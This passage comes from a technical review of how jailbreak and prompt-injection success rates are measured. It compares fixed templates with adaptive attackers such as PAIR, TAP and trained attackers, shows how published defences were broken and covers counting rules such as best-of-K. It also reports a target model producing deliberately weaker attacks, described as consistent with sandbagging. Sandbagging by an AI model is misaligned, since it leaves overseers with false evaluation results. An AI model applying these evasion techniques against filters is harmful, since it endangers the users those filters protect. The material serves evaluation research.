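Testers have to decide what information and access to give the attacker. PAIR needs only the target's replies, which any customer can get, while the method of Zou and colleagues needs the model's internal weights, which only the developer has unless the model is open. Between these extremes, testers can tell the attacker which filters surround the target or let it practise on the target beforehand. The GRPO attacker had already trained against GPT-4.1, and its small budget of five messages doesn't include the ones it sent during training.

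The budget needs a unit as well as a number. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, gave each method ten runs of the target per task, but a budget of ten meant different things for different methods. MUZZLE, one of the rival methods, revises its attack many times against a bare language model before every run, so counting only the runs understates its effort. StepJack, another rival, completes all ten rounds of revision before the target is involved and never sees how the target responds.

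The test's designer must also decide whether the attacker may start again. GOAT opens a fresh conversation after each failure. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) allowed conversations of eight turns and up to three retries, and let the attacker rewind to an earlier turn at which the target was still complying. Rewinding removes the later refusals from the conversation but keeps the progress made before them. Some chat products let users edit an earlier message, which has the same effect. A customer of our shop can probably reopen the chat but can't remove only the assistant's last answer, so a test that allowed rewinding would overstate the risk from customers.

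Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with the same attackers but varied the strength of the judge that gave them feedback. The share of objectives reached within 25 attempts hardly changed. Stronger judges were better at picking out the most promising message, but they didn't help the attacker write better ones. This may be because the judge's score gives the attacker little information beyond what is in the target's reply.

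An explanation of the failure seems to help more. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated telecom, customer-management, workflow and coding environments, and used a state check to decide whether each attack succeeded. After each failed attack, a critic diagnosed what had gone wrong, and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. The success rate was 57.3% when the critic was a fresh copy of the model reading a record of the attempt, and 63.2% when the critic was the target itself, still in the session where the attack had failed.

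Much of that advantage came from the target's private reasoning. In a separate comparison, removing the reasoning from the target's session before asking for the diagnosis lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of attack. A developer looking for weaknesses has good reason to use such feedback. But few outside attackers can question the target about its reasoning, so a success rate obtained this way applies only to attackers with that access.

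### The attacker as part of the instrument

A fixed prompt list is the same for every target, but in a live search the prompts depend on the attacker, so the success rate reflects both the attacker and the target. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly define the quantity that red teaming estimates relative to a threat model, which is an account of who is attacking and how.

The *JailbreakSkill* experiments show how much this matters. Wen and colleagues ran several attackers with the same AdvBench objectives, the same final judge and the same limit of ten messages. These are the results for three of their eight targets:

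| Target model | PAIR | TAP | JailbreakSkill, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 66.5% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 19.6% | 13.9% |

In PAIR's results alone, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 look equally hard to attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the weakest of the three. With TAP or JailbreakSkill as the attacker, Llama is by far the weakest. Changing the attacker can therefore reverse a comparison between models, so a tester who wants to rank targets needs more than one attacker. Oddly, PAIR, the oldest and simplest of the three methods, did better than the other two against GPT-5.4, even though its average across all eight targets was much lower (32.7%, compared with 70.9% for TAP and 72.0% for JailbreakSkill).

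The choice of attacker model also affects the score, even when the search method stays the same. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three different attackers and got 88% with Mixtral, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. The default set-up with Mixtral scored 93% in another experiment, so gaps of a few points between attackers may mean little, but the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is harder to dismiss.

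Panfilov and colleagues studied how an attacker model's general capability relates to its success, using more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench behaviours, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The correlation was strongest for the social-science parts of the test, such as psychology, so they speculated that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

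For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. They converted each MMLU-Pro score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and fitted a line for each target. The typical line was:

log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, about as good as the best in the study, the formula predicts that it will reach 68% of objectives against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores the same as itself, and 9% against one that scores 80%. The calculation doesn't include the quality of the target's safeguards, which shows up only in how far a target's results differ from the prediction. Four early Llama models, for example, were much more resistant than their test scores would suggest.

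A company that tests each new model with the same old attacker model should therefore expect the attacker's success rate to fall simply because the company's models are getting more capable. The newer models do resist that attacker better, but real attackers get new models too, and an up-to-date attacker might succeed as often as ever.

The formula probably won't stay accurate for long. It uses general capability as a stand-in for skill at attacking, and Panfilov and colleagues warned that training a weak model specifically to attack could break the link. A year later, the GRPO work did much the same thing with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, whose success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 27.5% to 90.0%. No plausible change in the model's general knowledge could explain that gain. The broader finding, that a better attacker gets a higher success rate against the same target, still holds and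 now looks better supported.

### When the attacker refuses

Most available models have had safety training, and many refuse to write attacks even when their instructions explain that the test is authorised. An attacker's refusal usually looks like any other failure in the loop. The target never receives a serious attack, but the test records the objective as not reached, which makes the target look safer than it is.

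Of the models Rahman and colleagues evaluated as attackers, only the Qwen-3 family complied consistently. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for only 16 of 100 objectives against the small model Llama 3.2 1B, and for 21 of 100 against Phi-3.5-mini. A tester who used that attacker and counted each of its refusals as a failed attack could have reported success rates of at most 16% and 21%. With Qwen-3 attackers, the rates were 84% and 86%.

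The GRPO experiments give an even starker example. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker, reached none of the AdvBench objectives against GPT-4.1. Models like it that reason before answering often recognise that the task is adversarial and censor themselves. After training, it reached 79.1% of the objectives with a single message each. The result from before training, published alone, would have made GPT-4.1 look completely secure against these attacks.

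Half-hearted attacks are harder to spot than refusals, which are visible to anyone who reads the attacker's output. Kang and colleagues compared two setups in which the target diagnosed each failure. A separate attacker wrote the next attempt in one setup, and the target wrote it in the other. When the target wrote the attacks, the overall success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%, and the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

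But refusals don't account for the whole drop. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. In OpenClaw, almost no tasks involved a refusal when a separate attacker wrote the attempts, but 84.0% did when the target wrote them. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, only 3.6% of tasks involved a refusal when the target wrote the attempts, yet success on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The model went along with the task but produced weaker attacks that failed to use its own diagnosis, which a check for refusals alone would have missed. The researchers describe this behavior as consistent with sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, but don't claim to know the motive.

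One remedy for refusals is to use an attacker without safety training. Pavlova and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which its developers had trained to comply whether or not a request was safe. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models so that refusals wouldn't distort their comparison. This deals with refusals but doesn't make a model better at attacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried uncensored models as attackers without training them to attack, and these succeeded between 11% and 55% of the time against GPT-4.1. One of them, an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-14B, reached 52.5% of AdvBench objectives in multi-turn attacks, while the ordinary version reached about 59% despite its refusals.

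Testers can also publish the attacker's refusal rate next to the attack success rate, so that readers can see how many objectives the target faced. Dropping the refused objectives and recalculating could make the success rate too high, because an attacker is more likely to refuse the worst objectives, and those may be the ones that the target resists most strongly. Running the refused objectives again with a more willing attacker avoids this bias and tests the target on those objectives too.

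### Petri and open-ended audits

The same loop can test for misbehaviour that is harder to define than a leaked code. Petri, the audit tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their training methods, is the best-known example. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tests for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests.

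A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, describing a scenario or a kind of behaviour to investigate. An attacker model, which Petri's developers call the auditor, makes a plan and then interacts with the target over many turns. It can simulate users and tools, so the target may appear to be working inside a company with access to email, although the auditor writes every message it receives. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions. The Decoder reports that the pilot study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios.

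Petri therefore outputs a set of scores for each transcript, which researchers use to find the conversations worth reading. In an illustration that Anthropic published with the tool, one transcript scores close to 1 for sycophancy but has the lowest deception score of the three shown. To calculate an attack success rate from Petri's scores, researchers have to choose a dimension and a cut-off score, and different choices will give different rates from the same conversations.

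Comparing two models with Petri is also less direct than comparing them on a fixed list. Both models start from the same seed instruction, but the auditor responds to what each one does, so they soon face different situations. A difference in scores may come from how the models behaved or from the situations the auditor happened to put them in. Running each seed several times would help separate these two causes.

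A target may also detect that the company, emails and users aren't real, infer that it is probably being tested, and behave better as a result. To address this, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It also added 70 new scenarios. The latest version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), it separates the auditor from the target in the software so that researchers can adjust each independently. This should make it easier to measure how much of a score is due to the auditor, by changing the auditor while keeping the target fixed.

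## How far apart are the success rates the two designs report?

Several groups have tested the same systems with both fixed attacks and live attackers. The best-known comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The researchers took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked them again with much more effort. Most of the new rates were above 90%, but results varied more between defences than that suggests.

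### Twelve defences, attacked again

The defences Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the model's prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist known attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that scan the target's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

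For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best. One was an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, which could read the methods section of the defence's paper. Another was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising candidates, with a budget of 800 queries. They also used human attackers and, against RPO, a method that needs access to the model's weights. On HarmBench, the trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if there had been no defence.

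They tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents with simulated office tools, which uses a state check as its judge. These eight allow the cleanest comparison, because Nasr and colleagues ran both AgentDojo's standard fixed template and their own search on the same four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is both a defence and a model. Averaging over the four models gives these attack success rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

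| Added defence | Fixed template | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% (0–35%) | 92.8% (75–100%) |
| PIGuard | 0.3% (0–1%) | 61.3% (49–71%) |
| MELON | 5.8% (0–23%) | 84.8% (71–95%) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 12.5% (0–25%) | 90.8% (69–100%) |
| Protect AI | 13.0% (0–31%) | 89.8% (81–94%) |
| Spotlighting | 14.3% (0–28%) | 86.0% (47–99%) |
| PromptGuard | 16.3% (0–35%) | 90.8% (75–99%) |
| Model Armor | 16.3% (0–33%) | 77.5% (56–90%) |

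Over the 28 pairings of a model with an added defence, the average success rate is 11% for the template and 83% for the search. The template got one try per case and the search got up to 800, so the gap reflects both better attacks and more attempts.

The fixed template succeeded between 15% and 35% of the time in 11 of the 28 pairings, all of which involve Gemini or Llama. In the other 17, it succeeded at most 6% of the time. Its success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 0% even without a defence, so the fixed test could not measure what any defence added to that model.

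The fixed test alone showed that some defences weren't helping. With PromptGuard, the template's success rate on Llama was 35%, the same as with no defence. The fixed test is misleading about other defences. MELON cut the template's rate on Gemini from 30% to 0%, but the search still succeeded 89% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, cut the template's rate from 35% to 5%, but the search reached 96%.

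PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini with PIGuard completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks that much ordinary data will also block some attacks. But Protect AI reduced Gemini's task completion by just as much, and the search still got past it 90% of the time.

The human attackers took part in a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the fixed template never succeeded, the search succeeded on 69%, and the people, counted together as a single attacker, succeeded on all of them. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it a lot.

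The same competition's success rates are much lower when counted by submission. In the challenges for which Nasr and colleagues give a breakdown, at most 44% of submissions succeeded against any model, and usually far fewer. Some of these rates were higher with a defence than without one. For example, 32.5% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the Protect AI filter, compared with 12.8% with no filter. This is probably because different people, with different amounts of practice, attempted the two challenges, rather than because the filter made the agent easier to attack.

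### A gap measured on hand-picked cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. It covers seven existing defences, tested with five families of fixed attack on 420 AgentDojo cases and with six adaptive attacks, including TAP, on 40 cases.

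For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. The increase varied widely by defence. PIGuard went from 5.7% to 50.0%, MELON from 6.0% to 30.0% and MetaSecAlign from 4.5% to 25.0%, while Prompt Sandwiching rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

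However, the 40 cases weren't a random sample of the 420. Running every adaptive attack on every case would have been impractical, so He and colleagues picked cases on which at least one simple fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model. Almost any attack should do better on such cases, and they don't report how the fixed attacks did on those 40 alone. The effect could be large. The best fixed attack against PIGuard succeeded on 24 of the 420 cases. If all 24 were among the 40, its success rate on them would be 60%, above the best adaptive attack's 50%. The true figure is probably well below that extreme, but part of the jump from 5.7% to 50% probably comes from how the cases were chosen.

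Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases is a fairer way to use these results. The table does this for Qwen3-4B, averaging over all the attacks of each type. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks that each defence prevented.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases | Prevented, fixed | Prevented, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
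| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | | |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 90% | none |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 89% | 61% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 88% | 35% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 69% | 13% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 49% | 49% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 30% | 13% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% | 13% | 12% |

PIGuard prevented nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and none of the adaptive ones. The choice of cases can't easily explain this gap, because the undefended model was tested on the same 40. MELON and PromptGuard also lost most of their effect against adaptive attacks. Prompt Sandwiching, which only repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, prevented about half of each kind. The results for the two filters, PIGuard and PromptGuard, fit an argument by He and colleagues that many defences learn to recognise the wording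 of known injections, so rewording an injection gets around them.

The first row shows that, surprisingly, the adaptive attacks did no better on average than the fixed ones when there was no defence, even though they were tested on the more vulnerable cases. The strongest adaptive attack, a genetic search with a budget of 200 queries, succeeded on 23 of the 40. But He and colleagues had chosen those cases because a simple fixed attack worked on them, so a handful of old templates, taken together, would have succeeded on all 40. This comparison is unfair to the search, but it shows that a search can miss weaknesses that a decent fixed set would find.

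He and colleagues also tested their own defence, RETA, and got 2.9% on both measures. This excellent result may not hold up when others test RETA, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked excellent when their designers tested them.

### Newly developed attacks and human attackers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an earlier comparison, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's stock attacks. The strongest stock attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

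The test's design rules out some other explanations for the gap. The red-teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, and CAISI measured the success rate on tasks they had held back. The new attacks were fixed before the test, so they couldn't have been fitted to the tasks in it. Both figures also appear to be for a single attempt per scenario, which is AgentDojo's usual practice (CAISI found in a separate test that repeated attempts raise the rate further). The red-teamers had made many attempts while developing the attacks, but once they had finished, anyone could have replayed the attacks as a fixed list and got roughly 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. A list written for the current target can therefore produce a very different success rate from a list written for its predecessors.

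Models have improved a good deal since then. CAISI later helped analyse the injection contest with 13 target models, in which attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants still found at least one successful attack against every model. CAISI argues that such contests are especially useful now that models increasingly resist known static attacks.

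*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an older study often cited as evidence that static tests miss what people can do, although it made a slightly different comparison. Researchers at Scale AI worked with experienced human red-teamers to test four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 HarmBench behaviours. Up to three people tried to elicit each behaviour in conversation, for at most 30 minutes each, while six automated attacks each searched for a single message that worked. The researchers counted a behaviour as reached by the automated attacks if any of the six succeeded. On the three defences tested both ways, the people's success rate was still between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher.

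One of the automated attacks, PAIR, wasn't static. The two sides differed mainly in that one used people holding conversations and the other used programs sending single messages. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison because people and programs had different limits on time, access and cost.

People's advantage over machines has also shrunk. Automated attackers such as GOAT can now hold conversations, and GPT-Red has outdone human red-teamers. In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, the human advantage came from the number of people taking part. One automated search beat two of the three individuals who tried every scenario.

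### Cases where the gap shrinks or reverses

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 7,826 harmful objectives against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed transformations of each request succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. TAP, the tree search, succeeded on 8.5% of objectives against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

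These rates have different denominators, because the fixed attacks had six attempts per objective and Franco counted each attempt separately. The fixed attacks succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they achieved at most 80 of the 7,826 objectives, or 1.0%. For Fable 5, the maximum is 17 objectives, or 0.2%. Even compared with these maximums, the search achieved over eight times as many objectives on Opus 4.8 and over twenty times as many on Fable 5.

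The exception is a later model, Fable 5.1. Franco didn't run the fixed transformations on it but did run a one-shot persuasion attack, in which an attacker model rewrites each request once without seeing any reply. This attack is neither a fixed list nor adaptive. It achieved 7.6% of the objectives, nearly as many as the tree search (8.8%). Against Fable 5, the same attack achieved only 0.4%, a small fraction of what the search achieved.

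In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) attacked agents connected to workplace services such as Gmail and Salesforce, and tried to separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of retrying. On a sample of 96, retries raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single injection, and letting the attacker adapt added another 8.3 points. They conclude that both contribute, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain from adapting runs from −4 to +21 points, so the sample is too small to show that adapting helped.

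Knowing which model is the target doesn't always help an attacker much. *False Floors* (2026) compared two adaptive attackers on five models. The first had to choose a single template for all five, and the second could choose a template for each. The second attacker's average success rate was about 10 points higher, but the gain didn't hold up once the researchers compared only runs with matching settings, and its rate on GPT-4o was lower. Both attackers could only choose from existing templates, so the result is weak evidence about attackers that write their own messages.

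A fixed set can even give the higher success rate. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the injection contest's successful attacks, the highest success rate was 53%, for Qwen3 VL, while no model's rate in the contest was above 8.5% of attempts. The replay left out every failed attack, so a higher rate from one design isn't always evidence of a stronger attacker.

### Level, order of models and order of defences

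People who say static and adaptive tests disagree may mean that the tests report different success rates, rank models differently, or rank defences differently. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The evidence is strongest for a difference in level between the two designs' success rates. When researchers compared old templates with an attacker developed for the target, the attacker nearly always did better, often by tens of percentage points. CAISI's result is the most convincing because more tries at test time can't account for it. But there is no typical gap to add to a static score to predict an adaptive one. In these studies, the difference runs from about zero for undefended Qwen3-4B to more than 80 points for several of the pairings that Nasr and colleagues tested. Chouldechova and colleagues would object to many of these subtractions because the two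 rates often estimate different quantities.

Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks mostly rank models in the same order. Averaged over all the defences, GPT-5 Mini was the safest model under both Nasr and colleagues' fixed template and their search, followed by MetaSecAlign, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under every attack that Franco ran on both. In He and colleagues' study, undefended Llama 3.1 8B was less vulnerable than undefended Qwen3-4B to fixed attacks (13.5% against 33.3%) and to adaptive ones (14.2% against 32.1%).

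The gaps between models are much less stable across the two designs than the models' order. Under the fixed template, the average attack success rate was 3% against MetaSecAlign and 26% against Llama 3.3. Under the search, the rates were 89% and 91%. Someone choosing between the two on the static result would have picked the safer model but greatly overestimated its advantage.

The injection contest supports the same conclusion for 13 models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the one clear exception. The Claude models were the most robust in both the contest and the replay, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable by a wide margin in the contest, but in the replay it did better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Some of the agreement results from the replay's design, because it included attacks that had already succeeded against the model being tested, and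 few had succeeded against the robust models (only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5).

The success rates also depend on which model a fixed set of attacks was taken from. Those 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a list made entirely of them would give Opus a perfect score. Rankings can also differ between two adaptive attackers, as the order of Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did under PAIR and TAP, so such disagreements aren't limited to comparisons of static and adaptive tests.

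The ranking of defences often changes between fixed and adaptive attacks. PIGuard was the best of the seven under He and colleagues' fixed attacks and the worst under their adaptive ones, on both models. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the fixed and adaptive averages it is about 0.1 on Qwen3-4B and −0.1 on Llama 3.1 8B. For the seven defences in Nasr and colleagues' table it is about 0.35. These figures are rough because each covers only seven defences, but they give no reason to trust a ranking based on fixed attacks. The ranking also reversed when human red-teamers replaced automated attacks. The defence CYGNET looked stronger than a related one called RR against automated attacks, but the human red-teamers had more success against CYGNET. Li and colleagues took CYGNET's automated results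 from its developers' paper, where every attack had failed, while their own red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours.

Defences can be expected to be less stable than models because their designers usually know the standard attacks and may train on them or tune against them. Two adaptive tests can also disagree about a defence. PIGuard came last in one study and first in the other, probably because the two teams set it up differently. It stopped Gemini from doing almost half its legitimate work in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but did not reduce the legitimate work Qwen3-4B could do in He and colleagues' tests.

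Some defences still help against attackers who adapt. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5 Mini trained to follow trusted instructions over untrusted ones. Its developers paid 127 people to attack it and keep refining their attacks. The attackers succeeded 36.2% of the time against the ordinary model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the trained model's output, even though they made more attempts per task against the defended versions. MetaSecAlign prevented 61% of the adaptive attacks in He and colleagues' study. It prevented almost none in Nasr and colleagues' larger search, but that search needed a median of 37 queries to beat it, compared with 14 for ordinary Llama 3.3. When an attacker has enough queries to push every rate towards 100%, the success rate no longer shows whether a defence slows attackers down or does nothing.

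The table collects the main gaps, along with the other differences between the two tests that could have contributed to them.

| Study | Target | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 28 pairings of model and defence | 11% | 83% | One try against up to 800 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 scenarios | 0% | 69% for search, 100% for people | People counted as one attacker |
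| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B with seven defences, best attack | 21.7% | 41.8% | 420 cases against 40 vulnerable ones |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B undefended, average attack | 33.3% | 32.1% | 420 cases against 40 vulnerable ones |
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | New attacks developed on other tasks, then fixed |
| Li and colleagues | Three defences on Llama 3 8B | Best of six automated attacks | 19.6 to 65.4 points higher | People in conversation against single messages, some of them adaptive |
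| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | At most 1.0% of objectives | 8.5% | Six fixed tries against a tree search |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | At most 0.2% of objectives | 5.0% | Six fixed tries against a tree search |
| Dingeto and Leeney | Workplace agents | One injection | 21.9 points higher | Retries account for 13.6 of the points |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 2.5% to 53% | 0.5% to 8.5% | Proven attacks only, against every attempt |

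## How much of the gap comes from the number of tries and the counting rule?

In most of these comparisons, the live attacker had more tries than the fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, gave the template one try per case and the search up to 800. Extra tries can raise a best-of-K rate a lot even if the attacker learns nothing from them. How much depends on how the chance of success varies across objectives, which a one-shot rate doesn't show.

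### From one try to K tries

Suppose each attempt at an objective succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

best-of-K rate for one objective = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A test covers many objectives, each with its own p, and its best-of-K rate is the average of this expression over all of them. Putting the average p into the expression instead can give a rate that is far too high.

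For example, suppose models A and B both have a one-shot rate of 2%. With model A, every objective has p = 0.02. With model B, 2% of the objectives succeed every time and the rest never do.

| Tries per objective | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A one-shot test can't distinguish these models, although they need different repairs. B's developer can list the few objectives on which attacks succeed and fix those weaknesses, but model A is slightly weak on every objective.

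Real models fall in between. Among models with the same one-shot rate, one like A always has the highest best-of-K rate, because extra tries help most when success on every objective is possible but not certain.

A counting rule can also make the success rate fall as the number of attempts grows. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an objective as reached only if all k attempts succeed, so its rate is the average of p^k. With two attempts, model A scores 0.04% and model B still scores 2%, so B now looks more vulnerable. This rule measures how reliably an attack works, whereas best-of-K suits an attacker who needs only one success.

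### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed two counting rules. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method with GCG, Zou and colleagues' method for computing attack strings. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Their method keeps the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples words. For each harmful request, they tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight replies from each, making 392 replies. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, they used 500 steps to compute a string for each request and then sampled a single reply.

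The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-shot rate. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the intermediate strings it produced.

A repeat of the experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. It used the same 100 requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 49 replies sampled at each combination of settings. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random.

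The difference between models A and B explains this. At more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more of the requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance. The average chance of success per try hardly changed, while the model became less like B and more like A.

### Resampling as a baseline

Most of a sophisticated jailbreak's success might come from extra tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but scored the unmodified prompts on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 public prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, a very random setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

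The same prompts had scored 31% on a single reply, so about 52 of the 57 percentage points between a plain prompt tried once and the best jailbreak might come from retrying. This split is rough because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different temperature and didn't have the original judge. They warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, though they expect the judges to agree in most cases.

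Every extra try gives a judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They sent unchanged requests repeatedly and got a success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded the answers. When they read the replies informally themselves, they put the rate at 42%.

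Even so, 42% is a lot for undisguised requests. Nguyen and colleagues used the standard temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models, so the result doesn't depend on extreme settings. They leave open how many of the extra successes reflect a real chance of compliance and how many are incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as compliance. Such errors are a bigger worry for the 83%, because high temperatures tend to make a model's writing less coherent.

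Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores a new jailbreak by its best of K tries should show that it beats plain resampling with the same K. The same baseline can split the gap between fixed and adaptive tests. Testers would run the fixed prompts once, then K times, and then run the adaptive attacker with K tries. Any rise in the success rate between the first two runs comes from retrying, and any further rise comes from better attacks.

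Dingeto and Leeney's test on workplace agents did roughly this, and retries accounted for 13.6 of the 21.9 points. CAISI's newly developed attacks raised the rate from 11% to 81% with apparently one try on each side, so retrying explains none of that gap. Nasr and colleagues' 72-point gap can't be split this way, because their template had only one try.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates, drawing on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the quantities the rates estimate be worth comparing. Such a quantity might be the chance that a certain kind of attacker achieves a goal picked at random from a certain set. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify the success criterion, the set of goals, the attacker's resources and access, and the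 rule for combining several attempts at one goal.

The comparison of 89% with 31% fails on the last of these, and would fail even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge. More data would narrow the confidence interval around each rate, but the two rates would still measure different things.

The other condition is *measurement validity*, meaning that each test must accurately measure what it is meant to measure. The prompts have to represent the goals, and the judge has to apply the success criterion correctly. The harmless questions about dating apps in the study by Chu and colleagues fail this condition.

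Readers often can't check the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. They also found that problems of either kind often can't be corrected afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

### How success grows with the number of tries

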